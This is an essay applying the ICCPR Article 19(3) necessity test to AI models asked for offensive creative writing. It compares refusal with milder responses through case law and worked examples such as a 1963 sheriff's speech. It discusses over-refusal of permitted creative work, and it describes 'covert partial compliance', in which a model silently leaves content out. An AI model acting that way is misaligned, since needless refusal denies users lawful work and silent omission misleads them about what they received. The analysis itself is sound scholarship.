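# Alternatives to refusing offensive creative requests under Article 19(3) of the ICCPR

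## The Article 19(3) test and the measures short of refusal

Article 19 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR) protects freedom of expression. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 1966, and it came into force in March 1976. Article 19(3), the article's third paragraph, sets the conditions under which a government may restrict what people say, write, draw or perform. A restriction must be based on law, serve one of a short list of aims, and be necessary and proportionate. The last condition requires the government to use the least restrictive measure that would achieve the aim.

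The Article 19(3) conditions concerned censors, courts and police forces long before chatbots existed. They now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence because people ask AI models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to write fiction, satire and verse, and some of what they ask for is offensive. A novelist might want a bigoted character who talks like a bigot, or a comedian might want a cruel song about a church. The model can write the piece, refuse, or do something in between, such as leaving out a passage, softening a slur or adding a note at the top. Anyone who uses the Article 19(3) test as a guide has to consider these intermediate responses carefully, because a refusal fails the test if a milder measure would have protected people just as well.

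### What Article 19 protects

The first paragraph of Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions and allows no exceptions. The second protects expression. Everyone has the "freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", across frontiers, in speech, in writing or print, "in the form of art", or through any other medium they choose. (*Right to Freedom of Expression*, a textbook chapter that also deals with AI systems, reprints the full wording.)

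The verbs "seek" and "receive" matter here as much as "impart" because they give readers a claim separate from the author's. Farida Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, stressed this in *The right to freedom of artistic expression and creativity* (2013). She observed that many restrictions on artists aim to keep a work from the public, and that officials often impose them in the name of that same public, which never gets to judge the work for itself. She also declined to define art or to claim extra rights for artists. Everyone has the same freedom, so a teenager's bad limerick starts with the same protection as a prize-winning novel.

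The fullest official reading of Article 19 is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). The Committee is a group of independent experts that monitors states' compliance with the Covenant. Its general comments carry weight as interpretation but do not bind states as the treaty does. *General comment No. 34* lists cultural and artistic expression among the forms of expression that Article 19(2) covers, and includes books and internet-based modes among the means. It adds that the paragraph "embraces even expression that may be regarded as deeply offensive", but that states may restrict such expression under Article 19(3) and Article 20.

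Article 19 protects a work even if it is offensive, but protected works can still be restricted. To support this point, the Committee cites *Ross v. Canada*, which the speaker lost.

The Committee is firmer on religion, a common target of satire. It considers laws against showing disrespect for a religion incompatible with the Covenant unless they stay within the narrow limits of Article 20(2) and also meet the Article 19(3) test. No state may use such laws to punish commentary on religious doctrine.

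### Legality and the closed list of aims

Legality is the first condition. A rule that restricts expression must be public, precise enough for people to know in advance what it forbids, and clear enough to guide the officials who apply it. General Comment 34 rules out laws that give those officials unfettered discretion, and it does not accept traditional, religious or other customary law as a basis for restriction. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* ties legality to notice and transparency, meaning that people should be able to find out what the rule is and who is restricting them under it.

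The second condition is that the restriction must serve a legitimate aim. A state may restrict expression only to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Other grounds do not count, even if they would justify limiting another right in the Covenant.

Article 19(3) does not list offence, or a company's wish to avoid an embarrassing headline, among the grounds for restricting expression. Somebody who wants to restrict an offensive story must therefore connect it to a ground that is listed, most often the rights of others or public morals. "Others" can mean individuals or the members of a community, including one defined by faith or ethnicity. Public morals is a narrower ground than it looks, because the Committee insists that limits based on it rest on principles that do not derive from a single tradition.

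### Necessity and proportionality

Most of the argument about AI models concerns the third condition, necessity, which General Comment 34 explains with two Canadian cases. In *Ballantyne, Davidson and McIntyre*, the authorities had prohibited commercial advertising in one language to protect the language of a particular community. The Committee considers such a prohibition unnecessary if the state could protect the language without restricting expression. In *Ross*, a teacher had published material hostile to a religious community, and the authorities moved him to a non-teaching post to protect children of that faith in the school district. The Committee accepted the move as necessary.

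Paragraph 34 sets out the proportionality test in a formula that the Committee borrowed from its earlier comment on freedom of movement. The formula contains three separate questions, though people often quote it as a single idea, "least intrusive means".

1. Does the measure work? It must be "appropriate to achieve" its protective function.
2. Is it the least intrusive of the measures that work?
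3. Is its cost to expression proportionate to the interest it protects?

Suppose a town council wants to shield small children from a gory play in the public park. It could put a warning on the posters, move the play indoors with an age limit, or ban it. If families wander through the park without reading posters, the warning doesn't work, so it fails at the first question however mild it is. The age limit and the ban both work, but the ban fails at the second question because the age limit restricts less. If the town has no indoor hall and only the ban would work, the ban is the least intrusive measure that works. It can still fail at the third question, because silencing a theatre company for the summer may be out of proportion to sparing some small children a fright, and the council would then have to allow the play.

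A milder measure does not rule out a stronger one under Article 19(3) if only the stronger one would protect anyone. Showing that a measure was the mildest effective option is not enough on its own to justify it.

The test compares measures that "might achieve" the aim, but General Comment 34 does not specify how well a milder measure must work to displace a harsher one. For example, an age limit might keep out nine children in ten where a ban would keep out all of them. Someone who accepts that the age limit achieves the aim will nearly always find a lesser measure available, while someone who insists on equal protection will find one less often. A good part of the disagreement over AI models stems from this choice, which usually goes unstated.

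The judgement must also take account of the form of the expression and how it circulates. Under paragraph 35, the state must show the precise nature of the threat "in specific and individualized fashion", and a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the harm. The authority for this rule is the case of the painter Hak-Chul Shin, whom South Korea convicted over a painting it deemed "enemy-benefiting expression". The Committee found that the conviction violated Article 19.

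*Katorzhevsky v. Belarus* (2023), a more recent case excerpted in *Right to Freedom of Expression*, shows how the rule applies to blanket categories. Belarus fined Pavel Katorzhevsky for sharing a link to an article on a social network. Sixteen days before the article appeared, a Minsk court had declared everything on the page that carried it to be extremist material, and the label automatically applied to whatever the page published afterwards. The Committee noted that the state had classified the article without assessing it individually and repeated that a restriction must be the least intrusive measure that might serve its purpose. A rule that made a model refuse every story containing a slur would be much the same, because it would also skip individual assessment.

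### Incitement and the Rabat factors

Article 19(3) permits states to restrict expression, while Article 20(2) requires them to prohibit by law any "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. According to General Comment 34, a ban under Article 20 must still comply with Article 19(3). The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 likewise treats Article 20(2) as an additional duty that does not replace the three conditions in Article 19(3).

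The terms are narrower than "hate speech" in everyday use. The *One-pager on “incitement to hatred”* (2022), a summary of the law, defines "hatred" as intense and irrational enmity towards a group, "advocacy" as requiring an intention to promote that hatred publicly, and "incitement" as statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against the group's members. A villain's monologue in an unpublished draft can therefore be full of hatred without being advocacy in this sense.

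Lawyers use the Rabat Plan of Action to draw the line in practice. It came out of workshops that the UN human rights office, OHCHR, ran in 2011 and 2012, and the experts adopted it in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012. The text is in the appendix to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan separates expression that is a crime, expression that may justify a civil suit or administrative sanctions, and expression that deserves no legal sanction but still raises concern about tolerance and civility. Shaheed applied this distinction to artists, concluding that what some people find morally objectionable is not necessarily something the law may condemn. Much offensive fiction, satire and verse presumably belongs in the third category.

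The plan then gives six factors for judging whether a statement is criminal incitement, and a statement has to meet all six.

- **Context** is the social and political situation at the time, above all whether it makes discrimination or violence against the group more likely.
- **Speaker** is the person's or organisation's standing with the audience.
- **Intent** means that negligence and recklessness are not enough, and neither is merely passing material on.
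- **Content and form** covers what the statement contains and the manner of it.
- **Extent** covers how far it travels and to whom.
- **Likelihood** means a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting actual action against the group, by a fairly direct causal route.

Content and form is the factor that bears most on creative work. Courts look at how provocative and direct the speech was, its style, the kind of arguments it used and the balance between them. Shaheed reads "form" as including artistic form. ARTICLE 19, which published its own six-part test in 2012, goes further and puts artistic expression among the forms that leave "little scope for restrictions". It points out that many works are meant to provoke very strong feelings but carry no message that incites people to act. It cites an Austrian case in which a court had barred a gallery from showing a satirical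 painting, with no limit of time or place. The European Court of Human Rights held that the injunction was disproportionate.

Two more of its examples show how content and intent run together. In *Jersild v. Denmark*, a television journalist had interviewed racist extremists and edited the material to give prominence to their most offensive remarks. The European Court found his conviction disproportionate, and it gave some weight to the distance he had put between himself and his guests: he introduced them as extremists and rebutted some of what they said. The other example is less comfortable. In 1996 the Brazilian entertainer Tiririca released a song that consisted of a long tirade about the smell and hair of Black women. A court dismissed the criminal case because the purpose of the song was to entertain. *Jersild* turned partly on things a viewer could see on the screen. The Tiririca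 ruling turned on what the singer was trying to do, and it offers little to somebody worried about what listeners did with the song. (The European Court applies the European Convention, not the ICCPR, and the Brazilian court applied Brazilian law, so none of these rulings settles what Article 19 requires.)

Extent covers the size of the audience, whether the speech is public, the means of dissemination (the plan contrasts a single leaflet with a mainstream broadcast or the internet), how often the speaker repeats it, and whether the audience had the means to act on it. It also covers whether a work circulates in a restricted environment or is open to everyone. This factor is awkward to apply to a text that a model writes in a private chat. The only audience at that point is the person who asked for it, and the model cannot know whether the text will later reach nobody else or a very large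 number of people.

### States, companies and the Oversight Board

The ICCPR binds states, not companies such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and no user can take a company to the Human Rights Committee. General Comment 34 does require states to protect people against private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, but only to the extent that the right is "amenable to application between private persons or entities", which leaves the scope of that duty unclear.

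Companies' responsibilities come from a different source, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect human rights and businesses have a responsibility to respect them. The Global Network Initiative interprets that responsibility as covering all companies and starting from the full set of internationally recognised rights. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a study of language models as content moderators, explicitly includes AI companies among them.

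It is less clear how much this requires of a company. Wisniak accepts that platforms, being private, may enforce rules stricter than human rights law, provided that their rules and practices respect necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination, a standard similar to that of Article 19(3). In *A framework of first reference* (2021), The Future of Free Speech went further, calling on platforms to moderate within Article 19(3), base their hate speech rules on the threshold in Article 20(2), and consider all six Rabat factors before acting. Both were writing about posts that users had already made. Whether a model restricts anyone's expression by refusing to write something is a separate dispute.

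The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews whether Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was right to remove a post or leave it up. It applies international human rights standards, including the Article 19(3) test. It has sometimes preferred putting a post behind a warning screen, which viewers must click through, to removing it.

### From full compliance to refusal

Wisniak suggests that language models could allow moderation short of removal, such as labels, added context or alternative perspectives. A model that writes has different options because it shapes the work before anyone reads it.

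Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene in which a landlady turns away a Jamaican couple from a London boarding house in 1958. The novelist wants her to use the slurs of the period and spend a page arguing that such people should go home. The model could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What the model does | In the boarding-house scene |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Writes the work as asked | The landlady uses the slurs and delivers the whole speech |
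| Added framing | Supplies context the user did not ask for: a content note, a preface, or a reply from the narrator or a character | A note on period language sits above the scene, or the husband gets a retort the novelist never requested |
| Softened slur | Masks, abbreviates or replaces a slur, or reports it instead of quoting it | The word shrinks to an initial and a dash |
| Non-extractable passage | Binds the hateful speech so closely to its scene that it would not work as propaganda if copied out alone | The tirade comes in scraps, between the kettle, the gas bill and the wife's silence |
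| Open partial compliance | Produces some of what the user asked for, leaves some out, and tells the user | The quarrel is there, the speech is not, and the model tells the novelist so |
| Covert partial compliance | Leaves some out and does not tell the user | The same shortened scene arrives as though it were complete |
| Refusal | Declines to produce the work, with or without a reason | The novelist gets no scene |

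The order of the rows is for convenience and does not rank the responses. Every response between full compliance and refusal is a lesser measure, meaning that it restricts the requested work less than refusal would. A model can combine these measures, for example by adding a content note, masking a slur and shortening a speech in the same reply.

The measures change a text in different ways. Softening a slur changes a word but can leave the landlady's argument intact, a page long and easy to quote. Making a passage non-extractable may keep every slur but changes what the Rabat Plan calls content and form, in the hope that a reader who lifts out a paragraph will find fragments of a character rather than text that could be used as a leaflet. Adding framing removes nothing, and its closest parallel in the case law is the way Jersild distanced himself from his guests.

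Partial compliance resembles a rule in General Comment 34, which allows states to ban a publication only if it contains specific content that they may legitimately prohibit and that is "not severable" from the rest. The landlady's speech can be removed, though this would weaken the scene somewhat. Once the model has written the speech as a non-extractable passage, removing it is no longer possible, and a censor might use that to justify banning the whole work. The answer would be that hatred so interwoven with details like a kettle and a gas bill is much less likely to count as incitement in the first place.

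Open and covert partial compliance can produce identical text, but the difference between them bears on legality. If a novelist knows that the speech is missing, she can learn which rule she ran into, and she can write the speech herself, ask again or go to another model. Otherwise, she may mistake the omission for a creative choice.

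## The view that lesser measures must be tried before refusal

On one view, a model should refuse a request for offensive fiction, satire or verse only if nothing milder would protect the people the work might harm. Someone who holds this view can agree that slurs do damage and that developers have good reason to worry about racist propaganda, but still object that a good aim is not enough to justify the harshest way of pursuing it.

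The argument runs as follows.

1. Refusal restricts the requested work more than any other response, because the user gets none of it.
2. The Article 19(3) test rules out a restriction if a milder one would achieve the same aim.
3. For a good deal of offensive creative writing, a milder response would protect other people equally well.

If all of this is true, refusal fails the necessity test even though the aim is legitimate. Some people would reject the first step of the argument because they doubt that a refusal restricts anyone's expression. If it does, the argument depends mainly on the factual claim that a milder measure would protect others as well as refusal does. The protection has to be equal because, if a milder measure only had to work fairly well, a critic could reply that the writer's freedom leaves someone else less protected.

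### Ballantyne and the English shop signs

The clearest legal support for this view is in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Communications Nos. 359/1989 and 385/1989* (1993), known as *Ballantyne*. Gordon McIntyre, an undertaker in Quebec, had a sign outside his premises that read "Kelly Funeral Home". In July 1988 the province's language commission told him that the sign broke the law, and he took it down. John Ballantyne and Elizabeth Davidson, who sold paintings and clothes to mostly English-speaking customers, had always used English signs too. In December 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the rule that such signs be only in French. A week later Quebec's legislature restored the rule for outdoor signs in a law known as Bill 178, invoking a clause that let the law operate despite the Canadian and Quebec rights charters.

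Quebec wanted to protect French speakers on a continent dominated by English, and it argued that the language people see on signs influences the language they go on to use. The Committee accepted that Bill 178 met the legality condition and that French speakers in Canada were in a vulnerable position. It still found a violation, because Quebec could protect them without stopping anyone from advertising in English. For example, the law could have required signs in both languages.

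Under that alternative, McIntyre keeps every English word and adds French ones. The closest equivalent for a model is added framing, which leaves the writer's text whole and places something beside it. The Committee also rejected Quebec's claim that advertising deserves less protection than politics or art, and it did not accept that some forms of expression may be restricted more broadly than others. A developer who follows that reasoning cannot let a model refuse a filthy limerick on weaker grounds than it would need to refuse other writing.

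*Ballantyne* is less helpful on whether the alternative would have worked. The UN Human Rights Committee cited no evidence that bilingual signs would protect French as well as French-only signs would. Nor did it answer Quebec's point about habits, under which English text over every shopfront is itself the problem. It did not need to, because it had already found that English signs did not jeopardise anyone's right to use French, and almost any alternative is adequate where there is no threat. Birame Ndiaye, a dissenting member, complained that his colleagues had treated the linguistic problem as non-existent or too minor to merit Quebec's response. The decision therefore supports the principle that a ban must give way to a milder alternative, but it offers little guidance where the threat is real and the alternative might not work.

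### What companies can do besides deleting

Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 37*, officials may prohibit a demonstration or other assembly only as a last resort and should first look for the least intrusive restrictions.

David Kaye applied similar reasoning to internet companies while he was the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. Kaye (2019) pointed out in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* that companies have a wider choice of measures than governments do. He listed more than a dozen things a platform can do about a hateful post besides deleting it, including attaching a warning, slowing down sharing, stopping the author earning money from the post, hiding it in certain countries, helping users to block one another and promoting replies. He wanted companies to check that a restriction is the least restrictive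 one available, as governments must, and to show this publicly when an affected user asks. He also wanted their responses to become more severe as the violations do. His 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council had already called on companies to show that any action against hateful content is necessary and proportionate.

Kaye took his procedure from the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad. In *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online*, Aswad (2018) assessed Twitter's hate speech rules against Article 19 and concluded that companies could and should base their rules on it. In Kaye's summary of her method, a company looks for ways to protect people without interfering with the speech, identifies the tool that intrudes on speech least, and then shows that its chosen tool achieves its goal.

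Kaye and Aswad had in mind posts that people had already written. Most of the tools on Kaye's list, such as slowing a post's spread or demonetising it, don't apply to a model that drafts a page for one person. Warnings and replies do apply, since a model can add similar framing to what it writes. The model's developer can also set age limits or suspend an account that keeps asking for propaganda. Kaye's list has no counterpart to softening slurs or writing passages so that they can't be extracted, and these measures are not obviously gentler than what platforms do. A warning screen over a post, which the Oversight Board has sometimes preferred, leaves the author's words unchanged, while breaking up a speech changes the work.

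A platform can add a warning to a post and delete the post later if the warning fails, but a model cannot recall text once the user has it. For a model, "trying" lesser measures first must therefore mean thinking them through before answering.

Lesser measures also need to be justified. Commenting on draft Council of Europe guidance on generative AI, Garay and González Mama (2025) argued in *CELE submission to the Committee of Ministers’ public consultation* that measures to reduce the risks of these systems can also restrict expression. They concluded that such measures should also meet the conditions of legality, necessity and proportionality. A graduated response must therefore include the option of applying no measure. If a model masks every slur by default where the full text would harm nobody, the masking fails these conditions for the same reason a refusal would.

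### A sheriff's speech in 1963

A novelist is writing about a small Southern town in 1963. Forty Black residents have come to the courthouse to register to vote, and the segregationist sheriff addresses the white crowd from the steps. The novelist asks a language model to write his speech, slurs included. Using a model does not put the speech outside Article 19. OpenGlobalRights' *Regulation of generative AI must protect freedom of expression* argues, about government rules, that a message does not lose protection because a person used a language model to shape it.

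The developer needs a published rule before it can restrict the speech. Suppose its rule allows the model to write hateful characters in fiction but not material that promotes hatred of a racial group. The novelist can then predict roughly what she will get. If the rule is only that the model avoids "harmful content", both a refusal and a masked slur fail on legality, because she could not have predicted either. A ban on slurs needs its own explanation. Kaye notes that the use of a derogatory term for a racial group would not, on its own, be subject to restriction under human rights law, and that a company that prohibits one anyway should give its reasons in advance.

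The obvious aim of a restriction is to protect the rights of others, here the right of Black people to live free from discrimination and threats. Kaye thinks companies cannot properly assess dangers to national security or public order, so a developer could not rely on those grounds. In General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee also requires a restriction to be "directly related to the specific need" behind it, so the developer has to explain how the speech would hurt anyone. A slur that the novelist asked for is unlikely to hurt her. Readers of the finished book may find the speech repulsive, but Article 19(3) does not list offence as a ground for restriction. The plausible danger is that someone copies the speech and uses it as propaganda, or that the user invented the novel to obtain propaganda.

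The next step is suitability, meaning whether a measure does anything about that danger.

| Response | What a propagandist could copy out | What the novelist loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | The whole speech, ready to use | Nothing |
| Added framing | The whole speech, once he deletes the note | Little, unless the addition is a retort that spoils the scene |
| Softened slurs | The whole argument, with dashes he can fill in | The sheriff's way of talking |
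| Non-extractable version | Scraps that mean little outside the scene | An unbroken speech |
| Refusal | Nothing from this model | The scene |

Adding framing and softening slurs do little to address the developer's stated worry about propaganda, because both leave intact the sheriff's case for keeping Black citizens off the electoral roll. Masking a slur might serve another purpose, such as sparing a reader who comes across the page by accident, but the developer can't switch to that aim to justify the measure.

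The non-extractable version does better. The sheriff's loudspeaker cuts out mid-sentence. He breaks off to tell a deputy to shut the gate, and he threatens a woman in the queue, by name, with losing her job in the school kitchen. He uses the slurs he would have used, but anyone who copies out a paragraph gets only fragments of abuse mixed with details of the scene. This is true whether or not the user is really a novelist, so the model does not have to judge whether the user is telling the truth, which is probably the measure's greatest advantage.

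Refusal is also partly effective, because it keeps this model's version out of circulation. However, recordings and transcripts of real segregationist speeches are easy to find, and a propagandist may well prefer them.

Two of the measures, the fragmented speech and refusal, address the danger, and refusal is much more intrusive. If the fragmented speech protects people as well as refusal would, refusal is not necessary under Article 19(3).

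Breaking the speech into fragments must still be a proportionate restriction. If the novelist is happy with fragments, the restriction is slight. But she may need the whole speech because the chapter is about how a fluent speaker wins over a crowd that includes doubters. Fragments would then ruin the chapter to guard against a remote danger, and the model should write the speech as she asked. On these facts, a developer could defend either version, depending on the chapter, but not a refusal.

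### The same speech as a leaflet

In a variation on this case, the user wants only the speech, as a leaflet. The sheriff, the year and the slurs are unchanged, and the words might even be identical.

The legality test has the same result, because the published rule already excludes material that promotes racial hatred and the user can read that rule. The aim is also the same, but the developer can now identify a more specific threat. The user has asked for the speech in a form that people hand to strangers, so nobody would have to extract it from a novel first.

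The main difference is at the suitability stage. The user wants the leaflet to stand alone, with no scene to tie its words to, so the model can hardly make it non-extractable. A note at the top saying that the text is a historical reconstruction is easy to cut off, and masking the slurs leaves the argument just as persuasive. Refusal is then the only one of the five measures that addresses the danger, which makes it the least intrusive one that works. The model could soften the refusal by offering to write the courthouse scene instead, but that isn't the piece the user wanted.

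Refusal is probably proportionate, but by a narrower margin than the ugliness of the request suggests. The Rabat Plan places a single leaflet at the low end of its scale for audience size. Kaye also stresses that declarations of prejudice, though ugly, fall outside what the Covenant prohibits if they contain no incitement or direct threat. A speech about a queue of voters in 1963 may incite nobody today. But refusal burdens this user fairly little, because such a leaflet takes no great skill to write and the user remains free to write it.

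The requester's purpose could reverse the result, since a film's props department might want the leaflet, or a museum might want it for a display about voter intimidation. Asking about the purpose delays the work by a minute and restricts it less than a refusal does, so anyone who favours a graduated response should want the model to ask before refusing whenever the answer might matter. But the requester can easily lie, and a liar would then get the leaflet, whereas in the novel example he got only fragments.

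A user can also get the leaflet in two steps, by asking for the scene and then telling the model to delete everything except the sheriff's words. The model can decline the second request for the same reasons it would decline to write the leaflet, and the user can keep the scene.

### Whether the milder measures work

The view that lesser measures must be tried first is weakest where it depends on a milder measure protecting someone. If readers ignore a content note, for example, refusal may still have been necessary.

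Kaye gives this view some support, because he places the burden of justification on whoever restricts expression. A developer that refuses must then show that milder options would fail, rather than leaving the user to show that they would work. But lesser measures also restrict expression, so the same burden applies to them. Under the last step of Aswad's method, a company that adds a preface to the sheriff's speech must show that the preface achieves something.

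Suppose that nobody has good evidence about whether prefaces work, and that no other lesser measure is available. The developer cannot justify a preface, because it cannot show that prefaces work, and it cannot justify a refusal, because it has not ruled out the preface. That leaves full compliance, even when the request poses a real danger. Anyone who finds this unacceptable will want to reverse the burden and let the refusal stand until somebody shows that a milder measure would work. They can also draw on Kaye, who counts hateful speech among the things that silence people, so a developer that permits too much of it also leaves some people less free to speak. Whichever way the burden falls, a lack of evidence pushes the developer towards full compliance or refusal, so a graduated response depends on evidence more than either of those does.

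The wording of the test does not resolve this. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27*, on freedom of movement, supplied the formula, under which a milder measure counts as an alternative if it "might achieve the desired result". A measure that is actually imposed must be appropriate to its aim. On a literal reading, a developer could be barred from refusing because a doubtful measure might work, even though that measure is not good enough to impose. It seems more sensible to apply the same standard in both cases, so that refusal is not considered unnecessary until there is some reason to think the alternative protects people.

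Kaye lists tools that companies can use and adds that not every tool suits every case, but he does not report how well they work. Companies had urged users to supply context alongside controversial posts, a measure that resembles added framing. In his 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he found it unclear whether this was feasible or effective.

The lesser measures differ in how much outside evidence is needed to assess them. Whether a preface or a masked slur protects anyone depends on how readers react, which can't be judged from the text alone. A non-extractable passage can largely be checked by copying out a paragraph and seeing whether it would work as a leaflet. That check has limits, because a patient user could cut the details about the loudspeaker, the gate and the cook from the sheriff's speech and join up what remains. But the same user could find a real speech from 1963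 with no more patience, so for this request the fragmented version may well protect people about as well as a refusal.

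## The view that lawful offensive fiction should be written as asked

A more permissive view holds that most offensive fiction, satire and verse threatens nobody's rights, so there is no need to compare refusal with milder measures. Offence is not among the aims in Article 19(3), and a restriction that serves none of those aims fails the test however mild it is. On this view, the model should write a filthy limerick about a bishop if it endangers no one, and the developer has no reason to weigh refusal against adding a content note or masking words with asterisks.

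Someone who favours a graduated response can accept much of this, since the right measure may be none. But they start by looking for the mildest response to whatever danger a request might pose, and a developer who looks for danger will find some in almost any offensive request. Someone who favours full compliance wants the developer to say whose rights are at stake, and how, before it changes a word.

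The most defensible reading of "lawful" is probably that no state could ban the work consistently with Articles 19(3) and 20(2). A poem that mocks a prophet is a crime in some countries, so a model that followed local law would enforce blasphemy rules that mostly conflict with the Covenant. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a report for The Future of Free Speech, set national laws aside when they assessed chatbots, partly because developers' terms usually apply worldwide.

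That reading leaves a gap in the argument. A state may put an age limit on a film that it could not ban, so a story can be lawful in this sense and still be open to a lesser restriction. To close the gap, a defender of full compliance has to show that adding a label or softening a word needs its own justification, and that there is seldom one for offensive fiction.

### A painting of a rice field

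Between July 1986 and August 1987, the South Korean artist Hak-Chul Shin painted a farmer ploughing a field with a bull. The farmer is sweeping Coca-Cola, Rambo, Ronald Reagan and South Korea's president into the sea. The upper half of the picture, which includes a mountain in North Korea, shows villagers celebrating a good harvest.

The police arrested Shin in 1989 under the National Security Law. A judge acquitted him and an appeal court upheld the acquittal, but the Supreme Court overturned it in 1998. At the retrial the court convicted him, put him on probation and ordered the painting confiscated. By Shin's account, the prosecution's art expert was a former North Korean spy who had once taught painting and now worked for a police research institute. The expert thought the houses in the picture resembled the birthplace of Kim Il Sung. Shin also pointed out that the National Gallery of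 Modern Art had exhibited a copy in 1994, during the case.

In *Hak-Chul Shin v. Republic of Korea* (2004), the UN Human Rights Committee held that Shin's painting "plainly" fell within Article 19(2). South Korea had not told the Committee which of the aims listed in Article 19(3) it was pursuing, although its courts had relied on national security. The state also had not shown what threat this particular painting posed, or why it had to convict Shin and seize his work. The Committee therefore found a violation and told South Korea to compensate Shin, annul his conviction and return the painting in its original condition.

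Shin had complained that the Supreme Court judges called the painting "active and aggressive" based on their own feelings about it. A developer would make a similar mistake by treating disgust at a racist monologue as evidence that the monologue endangers anyone. The expert took the painting's scenery as a political message from the painter, much as a crude filter treats a villain's slur as the opinion of the person who asked for the scene.

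*Shin* is good authority for placing the burden of proof on whoever restricts a work. It has limited use beyond that, because South Korea offered so little argument that the UN Human Rights Committee never had to weigh a serious claim of danger. The case also involved a conviction and a confiscation, which are far more severe than a content note, and it leaves open whether a developer needs the same kind of reason to mask a word.

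### A warning label on a book of fairy tales

The closest ruling on labels is *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), a Grand Chamber judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. It rests on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, not on the ICCPR.

Neringa Dangvydė Macatė was a Lithuanian children's author. In December 2013 a public university published her *Amber Heart*, six fairy tales for children of nine or ten. In one, a prince marries a tailor, and in another, a princess marries a shoemaker's daughter. The following March, after a newspaper article about the book, eight members of parliament wrote to the rector to object, and he recalled the unsold copies from the shops. The state's Inspectorate of Journalist Ethics then concluded that the two stories were harmful to minors. It recommended a label warning that the book might be bad for children under 14, or the short form "N-14".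 A year after the recall, the university put the remaining copies back on sale with warning labels. Macatė sued, lost in the Lithuanian courts and took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. She died in 2020, and her mother continued the case.

Lithuania's defence closely resembles the argument for putting a content note on a model's output. The government said that nobody had altered the text or banned the book, and that the labels were only informational. Parents and librarians could ignore them, and some libraries did. Another publisher had released a second edition with a rainbow sticker and no warning.

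The Court still found an interference with Macatė's freedom of expression. The year-long recall had made the book harder to get. The labels were advisory, but they were likely to put many parents off a book whose intended readers were all under 14, because parents could be expected to trust a public authority and similar labels appeared on violent and sexually explicit material. The Court added that the restrictions had damaged Macatė's reputation and could discourage other authors from writing similar books.

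The Lithuanian government said it had acted to shield children from sexually explicit material and from stories that belittled heterosexual couples. The Court could find neither in the book. It concluded from the history of the law behind the label that the real aim was to keep children from stories that present same-sex relationships as essentially equivalent to others. The Court held that this aim was not legitimate, and all the judges agreed that Lithuania had violated Article 10.

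The Court stopped there, without asking whether a label was proportionate or milder than a ban. The main lesson a defender of full compliance can take from the case is that a developer cannot justify a pointless content note by saying it could have refused the whole story.

The judgment also supports the claim that changing a text is a restriction, although no one had changed the text of *Amber Heart*. If a sticker on the cover can interfere with an author's expression, replacing her words would seem to interfere with it more. Masking a slur or adding an unrequested preface would then need a legitimate aim, just as a refusal does.

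*Macatė* is an awkward precedent for offensive fiction, though. The book promoted tolerance, and the European Court of Human Rights said in the same judgment that insulting or belittling people because of their sexual orientation is never acceptable under the Convention. It also cited an earlier case in which it had let a state restrict children's access to material that made serious and prejudicial allegations against sexual minorities. This reasoning would offer little support for a comic poem that sneers at gay men, but a novel in which a character sneers at them is easier to defend because a novelist can show contempt without sharing it.

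The treaties also differ. Article 10 of the European Convention covers "formalities, conditions, restrictions or penalties", while Article 19(3) of the ICCPR refers only to "restrictions". An advisory label is easier to classify as a formality or condition than as a restriction. The two bodies are closer on the question of aims. In *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), which the judgment quotes, Russia had fined a woman for displaying, near a school, posters that declared homosexuality normal. The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation of Article 19 read together with the Covenant's ban on discrimination, though the case did not involve a label.

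None of these authorities establishes that a content note on an offensive story violates free expression. The ICCPR authorities protect offensive expression but don't address labels, and the European one concerns a label on a book that was offensive only to people who object to its subject.

ARTICLE 19, David Kaye and the LGBT rights group ILGA-Europe, who intervened for Macatė, told the Court that labels could be justified if they were neutral, such as one giving a book's genre, or if evidence showed a need for them, as it might for explicit violence. In *Lithuania warning labels on a book incompatible with free speech standards*, ARTICLE 19 asked whether a state may restrict artists with warning labels, "especially" when the warning concerns sexual orientation or gender identity. A warning about members of a protected group should be suspect from the start. By that standard, it is fairly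 easy to defend a note saying that a story contains racial slurs from the 1950s, but not one saying that a story "may be harmful" because its heroine is a lesbian.

### Restricting publication instead of writing

The Future of Free Speech urged social media platforms to moderate within Article 19(3) and later applied the same argument to AI models. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama concede that companies have their own freedom of expression, but still think Article 19 should guide developers because a few companies supply the chatbots most people use. If those companies all avoid the same subjects, a user who is refused has few alternatives.

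Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue mainly from the Rabat factors of extent and likelihood. A social media post reaches people who never asked for it, while a chatbot's answer goes to the person who requested it. Harm is therefore more remote when a model writes something than when somebody publishes it. They conclude that most limits on hate speech, if limits are needed at all, should apply to the systems that enable publication. They were surprised to find that developers' hate speech rules were stricter than those of social media platforms, and they say these rules disadvantage people who use chatbots for artistic purposes, among others. They suggest that developers could give users more control over what they see instead of imposing a general ban.

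The argument fits well with *Shin*, because a specific threat is much easier to show after publication, when the speaker, the audience and the occasion are known. A developer has none of this information when a user asks its model for a racist monologue, so it is poorly placed to justify a restriction. A publisher or platform can still decide later whether to carry the text.

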